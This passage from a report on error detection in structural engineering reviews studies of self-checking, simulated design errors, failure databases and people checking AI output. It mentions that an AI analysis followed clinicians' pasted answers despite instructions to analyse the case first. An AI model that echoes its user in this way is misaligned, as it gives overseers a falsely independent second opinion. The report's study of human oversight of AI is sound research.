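When people checked their own work, the pattern for size reversed, and they were much better at finding small errors than large ones. According to Bea, they caught minor slips in calculation but not errors that came from a misconception, an oversight or a misunderstanding, and they seldom seemed to doubt a design decision once they had made it. He also cites Hillemier, whose 1982 study of major projects led to a similar observation about teams, that they hardly ever correct errors made at the preliminary stage in the choice of structural system.

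This is consistent with the result for detailed checks. A student who wrongly thinks that a beam has fixed ends will calculate the moment correctly for fixed ends and agree with it on a second reading. The error is large because the assumption is wrong. Another engineer, who may see the supports differently, has a better chance of noticing it. A large slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, should still be easy for its author to find.

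The self-checking data came from the examination scripts of engineering undergraduates, according to the abstract by Stewart and Melchers, although Bea describes all of the surveys as questionnaires completed by Australian design firms. Only the data on detailed and overview checks came from practising engineers. Students in an examination are short of time and have little experience of what a normal answer looks like. Professionals may well be better at spotting their own large errors, so the result is better evidence of how misconceptions survive self-checking than of how often experienced designers miss their own.

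### Quick judgements of eleven beams

In an experiment on overview checking, 105 practising engineers judged whether simple designs were adequate. The 11 designs were all simply supported beams, each with a different arrangement of loads. The task resembles the overview check of the roof beam in the first section.

More experienced engineers were no better at telling a safe beam from an unsafe one, but once they had judged a beam to be safe, they were better at recognising whether it was larger than necessary. As Bea points out, engineers put great weight on experience as a protection against error, and this result suggests that they may be wrong to. However, the test is narrow, because everyone who takes part in such a survey is trained to size a simple beam, and the loads and supports are given. Experience may help more with an unusual structure or with noticing a missing load.

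Bea does not give the overall share of correct judgements, so the survey provides no detection rate for overview checks. He also gives no false alarm rates for any of the checks. Those rates matter most for overview checks, because a reviewer who called every beam unsafe would find every unsafe beam.

A later project interviewed 35 practising structural engineers about how they make such judgements. The US National Science Foundation funded the interviews so that universities could teach the engineers' methods. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) draws ten quick checks from them. The article is a useful record of what engineers believe works, but nobody tested the checks on calculations with known errors.

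### Simulated designers and simulated checks

In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers call their data limited and their results preliminary. Later research mostly put such data into computer simulations instead of repeating the experiments. Such a simulation divides a design into small steps and gives each step a probability of error. At each step, the computer draws a random number to decide whether an error occurs and, if so, a second one to set its size. It then carries the wrong value through the rest of the calculation. After thousands of repetitions, the researcher can count how many designs end up wrong, with and without a simulated check.

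*Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) applied this method to the design of a concrete beam. The design has 11 steps, from looking up a deflection limit to choosing the number and size of steel bars. The error rates came mostly from earlier surveys, including 1.28% for a single arithmetical operation by an undergraduate and 2% for a value that a professional engineer reads off a chart. The simulated designer looks at intermediate results and repeats earlier steps when one seems unreasonable. For the beam's depth, "unreasonable" means more than 50% above or below the correct value.

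The share of designs without any error rose from 86% to 93%. The effect differed greatly between types of error.

| Type of step | Errors per 1,000 designs before self-correction | After self-correction | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing bars from a table | 12 | 12 | 1% |
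| All | 285 | 76 | 73% |

Arithmetic errors can be out by a factor of ten or a hundred, which makes the result look absurd. But someone who misreads a table usually takes the number from the next row or column, which gives a plausible answer. Table errors made up 18% of all errors before self-correction and 46% after it. A solver causes a similar shift in AI-generated calculations.

The overall 73% is uncertain, because Stewart's counts of designs with no errors, one error, two errors and so on imply only about 170 errors per 1,000 designs before self-correction, not 285. On that count the check removed just over half. The simulation also leaves out much of what the surveys found to be difficult. It includes slips but not deliberate wrong decisions, such as an unsuitable load combination, and the simulated designer cannot forget a step without stopping. The 50% limit makes the check look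 more effective in one respect, because the computer measures from the correct answer, whereas a real designer has only a rough sense of what that answer is. Even so, an error like the roof beam's wrong snow load would stay within the limit.

The few errors that remain greatly increase the probability of failure. In the simulation, this probability is about 0.09% for an error-free beam and averages 4.5%, almost 50 times as high, for a beam with one remaining error. Some errors make the beam stronger than it needs to be, so the high average comes from a smaller number of very weak beams.

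De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a beam in a Dutch office building and added a check by a superior. Without any check, 22% of the designs had an error in the amount of steel at the top of the beam. Self-checking reduced this to 15%, and the superior's check reduced it further to 11%. Self-checking therefore corrected about a third of the wrong designs, and the superior corrected about a quarter of those that remained.

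In this model, the designer or superior checks whether a result falls within the range they consider realistic. If it doesn't, the computer repeats the step, but after two attempts it carries on with the wrong value. This check mainly stops extreme errors. The superior's check almost eliminated designs with very little top steel and reduced the calculated failure probability by 69% to 81%, depending on the type of beam and the designer's experience. However, it reduced the share of wrong designs by only about a quarter. A reviewer can therefore miss most errors and still remove most of the risk of failure, provided that the dangerous errors produce results that look unrealistic.

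All of these figures are model outputs. De Haan and colleagues warn that the error probabilities behind them are quite subjective and still need calibration against real cases. They consider the results useful only for comparing one design process with another. The 89% is therefore not the share of designs leaving a Dutch office that are correct, and "a third" and "a quarter" are not measured detection rates.

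In another simulation study, *Error Control in Member Design*, Stewart and Melchers found that two separate checks are often nearly enough, but this holds only if the two checkers tend to miss different errors. *Optimization of Structural Design Checking*, also a simulation study, examines how much checking is worth its cost.

### The same reviewers, different errors

The appendix to Bea's report for the Ship Structure Committee gives a numerical example, taken from his earlier work with Paté-Cornell, of how much a detection rate can shift with the mix of errors. It follows the design of an offshore platform through three people: the lead engineer, the engineering manager and the constructor. The example distinguishes gross errors, which nobody would defend, from errors of judgement, which are open to interpretation. Either kind can be of high or low severity. The probabilities are illustrative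 and based on expert opinion, not measurements.

| Error | Lead engineer finds it | Manager finds it | Constructor finds it | Corrected once found | Found and corrected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, high severity | 45% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 87% |
| Gross, low severity | 20% | 65% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Judgement, high severity | 20% | 50% | 10% | 60% | 38% |
| Judgement, low severity | 5% | 30% | 1% | 20% | 7% |

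The last column follows from the others. All three people miss a gross error of high severity with a probability of 0.55 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 3.3%, so at least one of them finds it in 96.7% of cases. The team corrects it in 90% of those cases, or 87% of the total. This calculation assumes that the three chances of a miss are independent.

In the example, most errors in the platform's deck are gross errors, because its design leaves little room for interpretation. Most errors in the foundation are errors of judgement about the soil. The same reviewers, with the same abilities, correct 48% of the errors in the deck but only 22% of those in the foundation.

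The example also allows for errors that someone finds but nobody corrects. An engineer who miscopied a number will change it as soon as a colleague points it out, but one who made a debatable assumption may defend it, and the assumption may stay if a deadline is close. In the bottom row of the table, reviewers notice about a third of the errors, but four out of five of those remain in the design.

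### From software inspection to a calculation sheet

Software inspection is similar to the detailed check. Inspectors read a program or its design documents for defects, either individually or in a meeting. In several experiments in the 1990s, meetings added little to what the inspectors had found on their own.

A calculation sheet is enough like a program for this to be a reasonable guide. Both consist of steps that a reader can follow in order, and a small slip in one step can spread to everything after it. An office that wants two people to check a calculation would probably lose little by having them read it separately and combine their lists. A meeting may still be useful for deciding which listed items are really errors, particularly when one concerns an assumption the author wants to defend.

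The comparison with software is weaker for errors that come from outside the calculation sheet. A programmer can run test cases to check whether the finished program does what the customer wanted, but an engineer has no such test for a wrong snow load. Rerunning the calculation gives the same answer, and waiting for the heaviest snow in fifty years is impractical.

In both fields, seeded-error experiments can test only errors that the experimenter thought of. Researchers tend to plant errors with a clear right answer, because otherwise they could not count who had found them, and this leaves out many disputes about judgement. People who know they are in a study of checking may also expect errors and look harder than they would at a trusted colleague's work at the end of the week. Both effects would make the 80% from the wind-load survey too high for everyday use. However, the engineers had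 no stake in that building and no responsibility for its safety, so some may have checked it less thoroughly than their own projects, which would lower the figure.

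## Experiments on people checking AI output

In the wind-load survey, practising engineers found about 80% of the errors planted in another person's calculations. No trial appears to have given engineers or engineering students AI-generated calculations with a known answer key and counted the errors they found, so the detection rate for such calculations is unknown. The best indirect evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in AI advice and measured the effect on doctors' answers.

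### The nearest studies in technical work

In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) surveyed 105 students on a statics course at Boston University. These researchers are not the group that built the frame systems. Large majorities of the students said they could tell whether an AI-generated solution was correct, but the survey did not test this. At the start of the semester, 45 of 100 students described trying a problem themselves before turning to AI. By the end, 36 of 99 did, and the number who let the AI guide them step by step had risen from 7 to 20.

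Other studies observed students using AI. Mirza and Rebello (2025), in *Help or Hype?*, found that physics students who used ChatGPT in an assessment generally did better than those who did not, although some of its responses were wrong. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyses 315 conversations from quizzes and concludes that students did not over-rely on AI. In 46 conversations, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. But the paper's notes list 59 conversations in which students followed irrelevant advice to a wrong answer, and in 46 of those the advice was correct in itself. The conclusion depends on whether correct but irrelevant advice counts as bad advice.

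The study with the closest design, *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), had undergraduates solve programming problems with an assistant that gave both accurate and deliberately wrong suggestions. Students who over-relied on the assistant more tended to trust it more afterwards and to be more satisfied with it.

*Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) is a case report of a physicist who explored the design of a particle detector with an AI system and corrected its mistakes, including a factor-of-two error and a circular argument. Experts do catch some gross errors in AI calculations, but without an answer key, nobody knows how many this physicist missed.

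### Over-reliance on a system that is usually right

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias in physicians using a language model, run from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI use, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the physicians chose to use the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

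Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case. Because the trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice rather than with no advice, part of the gap is help that only the control group received.

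A study of 27 radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found a larger effect. The radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience helped here, unlike in the survey of engineers judging simple beams, but wrong suggestions still cut the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists by almost half.

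Other studies compare people's accuracy after wrong advice with their accuracy unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI answer. The physician was initially right and the AI wrong in 48 decisions, and the physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of them (35%).

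Some reported rates are much lower. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's result in only 0.6% of observations, or 0.2% by a stricter count of harm from wrong AI output. But these are shares of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. The 17 lost answers in the dermatology study are likewise only 2.3% of its 736 decisions. These percentages are useful for showing how often the whole process goes wrong, but a detection rate has to be calculated from only the cases in which the AI was wrong.

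*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. This is the closest result to a detection rate for AI-written work. If engineers caught 30% of the errors in AI calculations instead of 80%, they would miss 35 of 50 wrong results instead of 10. That difference is a reason to test engineers directly, but the physicians' result is not a forecast of how engineers would do, because a message to a patient has fewer steps to verify than a calculation.

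It is also unclear how much fluent language contributes to over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly. The radiologists over-relied on a system that showed them only a suggested category, so over-reliance can occur without persuasive prose.

### Rare errors and the measure d′

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a low-prevalence effect known from airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the proportion in advance. At higher proportions they missed a smaller share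 and raised more false alarms. A second experiment, with 39 students and proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%, showed the same trend.

These students may not have become worse at recognising cancer cells. They may simply have needed more convincing before they said yes. A measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") separates the two explanations. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a paper from September 2026, use it for human checking:

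d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the detection rate, d, and a is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) = 0, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(10%) = −1.28. Someone who flags results at random has a d′ of zero.

The reviewer from the first section, who finds 70% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct results, has a d′ of 1.81 (0.524 + 1.282). A colleague who finds 80% of the errors but flags 20% of the correct results has a d′ of 1.68, so the colleague catches more errors but is slightly worse at telling correct results from incorrect ones.

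Suppose the first reviewer sees few errors for months and becomes reluctant to raise an alarm, so that the false alarm rate drops to 2%. The reviewer's ability is unchanged, with d′ still at 1.81, but the detection rate falls to 40%, and the reviewer misses 30 of the 50 wrong results instead of 15.

Planted-error experiments contain far more errors than a good AI system should produce on routine work. Half the cases in the ChatGPT-4o trial had flawed advice, as did 12 of the 40 later mammograms. The wind-load survey gave engineers one set of calculations with several errors. At an error rate of 5% or less, reviewers might well do worse than in any of these studies. The size of the drop is unknown for calculations. Reading a sheet line by line for half an hour is very different from glancing at a cell, and whether a multiplication is wrong doesn't depend on how often such errors occur.

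Alarms are also less reliable when errors are rare. At an error rate of 5%, 27% of the first reviewer's original flags pointed to a real error, but at 1%, about 7% would. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests language models as checkers of medical-physics calculations, similarly finds that if 1% of the calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from seven of the models' result checks would be real. A person who keeps investigating false alarms may start to dismiss alarms, including some real ones.

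### Anchoring on a shown answer

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first number one sees. Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974, and researchers now measure it with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose a reviewer roughly estimates the roof beam's bending moment at 300 kNm, sees an AI answer of 245 kNm and settles on 272 kNm. The reviewer has moved 28 kNm of the 55 kNm towards the AI's answer, so the weight is about 0.5.

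In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI estimate shown. Half the images in each round had a time limit. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate carried almost as much weight as the expert's own first estimate, and it carried more under time pressure. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right when working alone gave a wrong estimate after inaccurate AI advice. The time limit did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

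The tumour study is a reason for caution about overview checks, because they are also estimates. Averaging makes no sense in a full recalculation, because if two bending moments disagree, one of them needs an explanation. Anchoring could still occur earlier, since a reviewer who has already seen a snow load of 0.60 kN/m² on the AI's sheet may read the snow map less critically or not open it. CG 300 guards against this by forbidding the designer and checker to exchange calculation sheets.

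One possible remedy is to calculate first and look at the AI's answer afterwards. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested the order with 70 US clinicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant (3.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. Both groups scored above the 75% that clinicians achieved with conventional resources.

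This result is weak evidence about how well people catch errors, because nobody planted any and the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so following it usually helped. A fair test would need planted errors and both orders (answering first and seeing the AI's answer first). In the dermatology and tumour studies, the doctors did answer first, and some still abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. Committing to an answer evidently doesn't stop the AI's answer from influencing people. It does leave a record of any disagreement, and an office could require someone to resolve that disagreement before the calculation goes out.

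Everett and colleagues also noticed anchoring in the other direction, from clinician to AI. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the prompt, and the AI's analysis seemed to follow them, although it was instructed to analyse the case before considering the clinician's view. An engineer who wants an independent second opinion from an AI system should therefore leave their own result out of the request.

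### Visible sources

Showing physicians an AI system's sources both helped and harmed them in a study by Chanda and colleagues. The system displayed the passages it cited, and the physicians judged whether each one supported the answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the answer and its sources. The table shows the results for cases where the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

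| Physician's judgement of the sources | AI right: physician switched to the right answer | AI wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were more willing to accept both right and wrong answers when the sources appeared to support them. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so the table does not prove that the citations caused the difference. A physician already inclined to accept an answer may have read its sources more generously. The lower right-hand figures are based on only 48 decisions.

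Whether the sources supported an answer still helped predict whether it was right. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions, and a majority vote decided whether any of them supported the AI's answer. The AI was right on 92.9% of the supported questions and 65.8% of the unsupported ones. Given these percentages, flagging every unsupported answer would have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (a detection rate of 54%) and flagged 25 of the 168 right ones (a false alarm rate of 15%), for a d′ of about 1.1. This is well below the d′ of the hypothetical reviewer in the first section, but it didn't require anyone to solve the problem.

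For a calculation, the rule would be to reject any input whose cited source does not contain the stated value. This would catch a snow load that does not appear on the cited map, but not one read correctly from the map but for the wrong town. A reviewer who saw the citation might also feel less need to check the value.

### Warnings, ratings and test errors

General training and warnings seem to offer weak protection against flawed AI advice. The physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial had training in evaluating AI output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

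Specific warnings have better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

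The trial tested the two parts together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed nothing. The traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so in effect the physicians had the result of a second check. The trial therefore does not show that a model's confidence in its own answer helps a reviewer. It also does not show how a stated error rate, accurate or inaccurate, affects a reviewer by itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this on an AI reviewer but not on people.

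Planting test errors in the normal flow of work addresses the low-prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues tried something similar on a commercial platform where people label medical images. In every condition, 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells, as did either 20% or 50% of the extra images on which labellers received feedback. When the share in the feedback images was 50%, labellers missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images too. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

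An office could copy this by slipping calculations with known errors into the review queue and telling reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. This would also measure the detection rate, which few offices can otherwise know. The office would have to track the planted errors so that none reaches a drawing, and reviewers would probably raise more false alarms. No one has tested whether the benefit carries over from quick image judgements to long calculations.

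Changing what the AI displays may help with near misses. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment on reporting illegal online content that compared conventional explanations with "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against the options instead of defending one. People lost less accuracy with the evaluative display when the AI was nearly right. The display helped less when the advice was entirely off the point, and there was no evidence that it stopped people from removing too much content when the AI's answer was too broad. Overview checks handle near misses worst, so evaluative AI deserves a trial with calculations. For instance, the AI might set out the case for free beam ends and the case for fixed ones, and leave the choice to the engineer.

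### Does showing the steps make AI work easier to check?

Many people would expect AI calculations to be easier to check than human ones, because an AI system can write out every step, cite every clause and use the same layout each time, whereas a busy engineer may skip lines. Yang and Wang's tests give this some support. They looked closely at three recent models, which mentioned the flaw even in the impossible problems that the models failed to reject.

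Explanations have worked less well in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites work in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses shown, even though the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that explanations do not consistently help, and that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify.

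A calculation step such as 1.35 × 2.45 + 1.5 × 3.60 is easier to verify than most medical explanations, like a highlighted patch on a scan, because the checker can recompute it. Showing the working probably does help checkers find errors in arithmetic, units and clause references. But AI systems that use analysis software make few arithmetic errors, and a fully worked sheet can be consistent throughout even if it starts from the wrong snow load.

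Extra steps help even less with omissions. In the experiment with patient messages, physicians found omissions about as often as other errors, whereas in the structural surveys omissions were found less often. Both of the physicians' detection rates were low, however. Fox and colleagues found that language models used as checkers were close to chance at detecting omissions in clinical notes. Detection improved to between 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions when the method first listed the facts that the note should contain and then looked for each one. An engineer could do the same by listing the expected load cases from the brief before opening the AI's sheet. The uplift combination for the roof beam would then be on the list, so the engineer would not have to notice unprompted that it was missing. No trial has tested this with engineers either, but the list takes little time to write.

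### Losing the ability to check

The people in all these experiments learned their trade largely without AI. If engineers stop doing calculations themselves, their ability to check may decline. The closest evidence is a colonoscopy study at several centres, cited by Gan and Gan. After the centres introduced AI assistance, the adenoma detection rate (how often doctors find a type of growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures done without AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain some of the fall.

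Gan and Gan build a mathematical model of an organisation that relies on an automated checker, keeps some manual practice, and pays for both practice and missed errors. A better checker makes each extra unit of human skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation keeps less practice. The model then gives the detection rate on the day the checker fails. The figures below illustrate the model with chosen parameters and an assumed false alarm rate of 5%. They are not measurements of any real organisation.

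| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Detection with the checker | Detection when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% |

In the middle row, people have a d′ of 2.99 with the checker and 1.645 without it. People without the checker could compensate by flagging results more readily. If they accepted false alarms on 20% of correct results instead of 5%, they would detect 78.9% of the errors, but they would have to investigate many more results.

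In the model, the squares of d′ add when the sources of evidence are independent, so the checker contributes 2.99² − 1.645², or about 6.25. An office could test people alone, the checker alone, and people with the checker to see whether the combination performs as well as the model predicts. A shortfall would suggest that people defer to the checker or that both rely on the same evidence.

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for maintaining skill. To keep an active licence, a US reactor operator must perform the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An engineering office could similarly require its reviewers to do a minimum number of unaided checks, and test them from time to time on calculations with planted errors. The tests would have to be large. Even with 100 wrong and 100 correct calculations, the standard error of d′ in the middle row is about 0.25.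 At a fixed false alarm rate of 5%, a reviewer with a measured detection rate of 50% could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 31% to 69%. At 35 minutes each, the 200 checks would take 117 hours, so most offices would have to pool results across their reviewers.

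## Records and surveys of checking in practice

Outside experiments, most of the evidence on checking comes from structures that failed. Since the 1970s, researchers have collected failure cases from insurers, newspapers and arbitration awards, and some have considered whether more checking would have prevented the failures.

### Failures that a check might have prevented

The best-known survey is Matousek and Schneider's 1976 study of 800 cases. Terwel, Boot and Nelisse report in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* that the cases came from insurance companies, and that the two researchers concluded effective control could have prevented many of the failures. In *Lessons From European Failures*, Hauser (1979) reviewed an investigation of about 800 European failures, probably Matousek and Schneider's. He found that very few errors were unavoidable and that a little extra checking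 would have helped considerably in a majority of cases.

A "majority" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. Investigators also made this judgement after the failure, when they already knew where to look. A checker would have had to find the error among many correct lines, so one more check would probably have caught a smaller share than the investigators judged.

*Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) reports that about 37% of the errors in Matousek and Schneider's 800 cases arose in planning and design. Of these, 34% were conceptual errors and 34% were errors in structural analysis. Matousek and Schneider also recorded how the people involved had dealt with the influence, such as a load, that later caused the damage.

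| Treatment of the influence that caused the damage | Share of 723 cases |
|---|---|
| Not considered | 26% |
| Considered incorrectly | 26% |
| Considered insufficiently | 16% |
| Considered, but risk accepted | 22% |
| Unknown | 10% |

A check has the best chance of helping in the second and third rows, where there was something on paper to question. The first row consists of omissions, which engineers rarely caught in the Australian experiments. In the fourth row, somebody already knew about the problem, so a checker could have helped only by changing the decision.

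A known problem can go uncorrected, as in a case described by Terwel and colleagues. In 2003, five balconies of a new apartment building in Maastricht, the Netherlands, collapsed and killed two people. During construction, people had noticed cracks in the lowest balcony, where a heavily loaded column stood on a small concrete ridge, and the builders had added a steel support. A criminal court fined the responsible engineer €22,500 because nobody had adequately checked the ridge or investigated the cracks further.

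Frühwald and colleagues also summarise an investigation by Walker, who attributed 90% of failures to gross human errors that checking and supervision could reduce. This 90% includes many problems that checking calculations would not prevent, such as poor erection procedures (13%) and unforeseeable events like sabotage and natural catastrophes (7%). Misjudged loads or structural behaviour, including that of connections, account for 43% of all failures, and serious mistakes in calculations and drawings for only 7%. A reviewer who repeats the arithmetic but accepts the loads and the structural model would therefore miss most of the design errors in Walker's list.

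Two of the main roof trusses at the Ballerup Arena, a cycling track in Denmark, fell in January 2003, when there was no snow on the roof. Investigators found several errors in the structural analysis and in the conceptual model of the main structure, and these caused the collapse. They also found minor defects in the timber, but these played no part.

### Caught errors are missing from the record

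Failure surveys cannot provide a detection rate because they include the errors that checkers missed but almost none that they caught. When a checker finds a mistake, the author corrects the calculation sheet, and researchers usually don't hear about it.

*ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) describes 275 errors that consulting engineers and government agencies in North America reported to an American Concrete Institute committee. About half the errors arose in design, but only 11 of the 275 were found before construction began. About three-quarters were found because the structure collapsed (39 cases) or cracked, leaked, settled or showed other distress (172 cases).

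If half of the 275 errors arose in design, checkers caught 11 of the roughly 138 reported design errors, or 8%. The true detection rate could be far higher, because respondents may have reported only a small share of the errors that checkers caught. Suppose that the other 127 errors are all the design errors that checkers missed. The survey would then be consistent with a detection rate of 50% if checkers caught 127 errors and respondents reported about one in 12 of them. It would also be consistent with a rate of 80% if checkers caught about 508 and respondents reported one in 46.

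The rate of recorded failures is q(1 − d)f, where f is the probability that a missed error causes damage and someone records it. A low failure rate can mean that authors make few errors, that checkers catch most of them, or that the structures have enough spare strength to survive the errors that checkers miss.

The source of the cases also affects what a survey finds. Terwel and colleagues compared three Dutch databases with a total of 741 cases.

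| Source | Cases | Main cause in the design phase | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in a construction newspaper | 401 | 15% | 51% collapsed fully or partly |
| Arbitration awards | 151 | 26% | 27% collapsed fully or partly |
| Confidential reports | 189 | 61% | 84% had no damage |

Newspapers report collapses and arbitration cases concern damage, so the databases built from these two sources contain few errors caught in time. The third database contains confidential reports made to a system similar to CROSS, the UK's scheme for reporting structural safety concerns. More than 80% of these reports came from building control officers and structural engineers, who often find mistakes before anything is built. This is partly why the share of design errors in the reports is about four times as high as in the newspaper cases. Another reason is that the cause of 120 newspaper cases is unknown.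 The three databases together contain only a small part of the mistakes made. One estimate puts the Dutch total at 20,000 building mistakes a year, although not all of them lead to failure.

Independent checkers could provide better data by logging every error they find, but even a complete log would not be enough to calculate the detection rate. If a checker finds 35 wrong results in 1,000, the base error rate may be 5% and the detection rate 70%, which leaves 15 errors undetected. The base rate could also be 10% and the detection rate 35%, which leaves 65. To distinguish between these cases, the office would also have to count errors discovered later or plant known errors in the calculations.

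### How much review offices do

Crocker and Eatherton (2023), in *State of Internal Design Review Process in Structural Engineering*, interviewed 22 design professionals from 16 US firms for a project at Virginia Tech. Eleven firms had a written review process, and the other five, four of them small, followed an unwritten one. Typically, the engineer who did the work checks it before each submission to the client, a second engineer reviews it, and the two discuss any comment they disagree on.

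Firms that design buildings typically spend about 5% as many hours on review as on design, with a range of 3% to 10%. The three bridge engineers reported 15%, 15% and 40%. For a building with 1,000 design hours, 5% is 50 hours, enough for about 85 checks of 35 minutes each, the time a thorough check took in the wind-load survey. But a building can need hundreds of calculations, and the reviewers also have to look at the drawings, so most calculations can get only a quick look or none.

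AI could make this worse if firms keep setting review time as a percentage of design time. If AI halves the design hours, the same 5% allows only 25 hours of review, although the building needs as many calculations as before.

Firms also don't always complete the process they have. The interviewees estimated that they carried it out in full on an average of 83% of projects. Crocker and Eatherton recorded 50% whenever a firm said it rarely applied the full process, so the true average is probably lower. Firms with someone in charge of enforcing the process were not clearly better at completing it. When one firm runs out of time, it reviews the work after sending it to the client and corrects any errors in the next submission.

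When asked which areas they examine most closely, interviewees in eight of the 20 interviews named the lateral system, the parts of a building that resist sideways forces such as wind. Interviewees named loads in only two interviews, although the choice of loads had some of the highest error rates in the Australian research. Review comments were most often about the load path, the route by which forces reach the ground. In four interviews, interviewees mentioned software problems, including wrong modelling assumptions and overreliance on the software.

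The interviewees review some designs from other firms, called "delegated" designs, more lightly. In 12 interviews, they said they check whether a delegated design fits the intent of the main design. They mentioned spot-checking a few of the designs in only five interviews, and checking the assumptions in four. A lighter review is reasonable because another engineer has sealed the design and carries the liability. An AI-generated calculation also arrives finished from outside the office, but no engineer has sealed it, so an office that reviewed it the same way would be relying on an earlier check that nobody had done.

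All these figures are the interviewees' estimates, and nobody counted the errors their reviews found. Crocker and Eatherton recruited interviewees through Virginia Tech contacts and expected that volunteers would know their firm's process well and describe it favourably.

Engineers may also check documents differently from how they say they do. Researchers at an Australian company that built mineral-processing plants asked engineers what mistakes they had recently found, rather than how they checked documents. The engineers mentioned only mistakes by other companies, nearly all of them minor, such as spelling errors. Their answers supported earlier evidence that they were passing the checks to the most junior staff, often students working part-time, and then initialling the documents as if they had done the checks themselves. The engineers were under constant pressure to avoid delays and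 thought of checking as unproductive, even though the projects were running late because mistakes were found so late.

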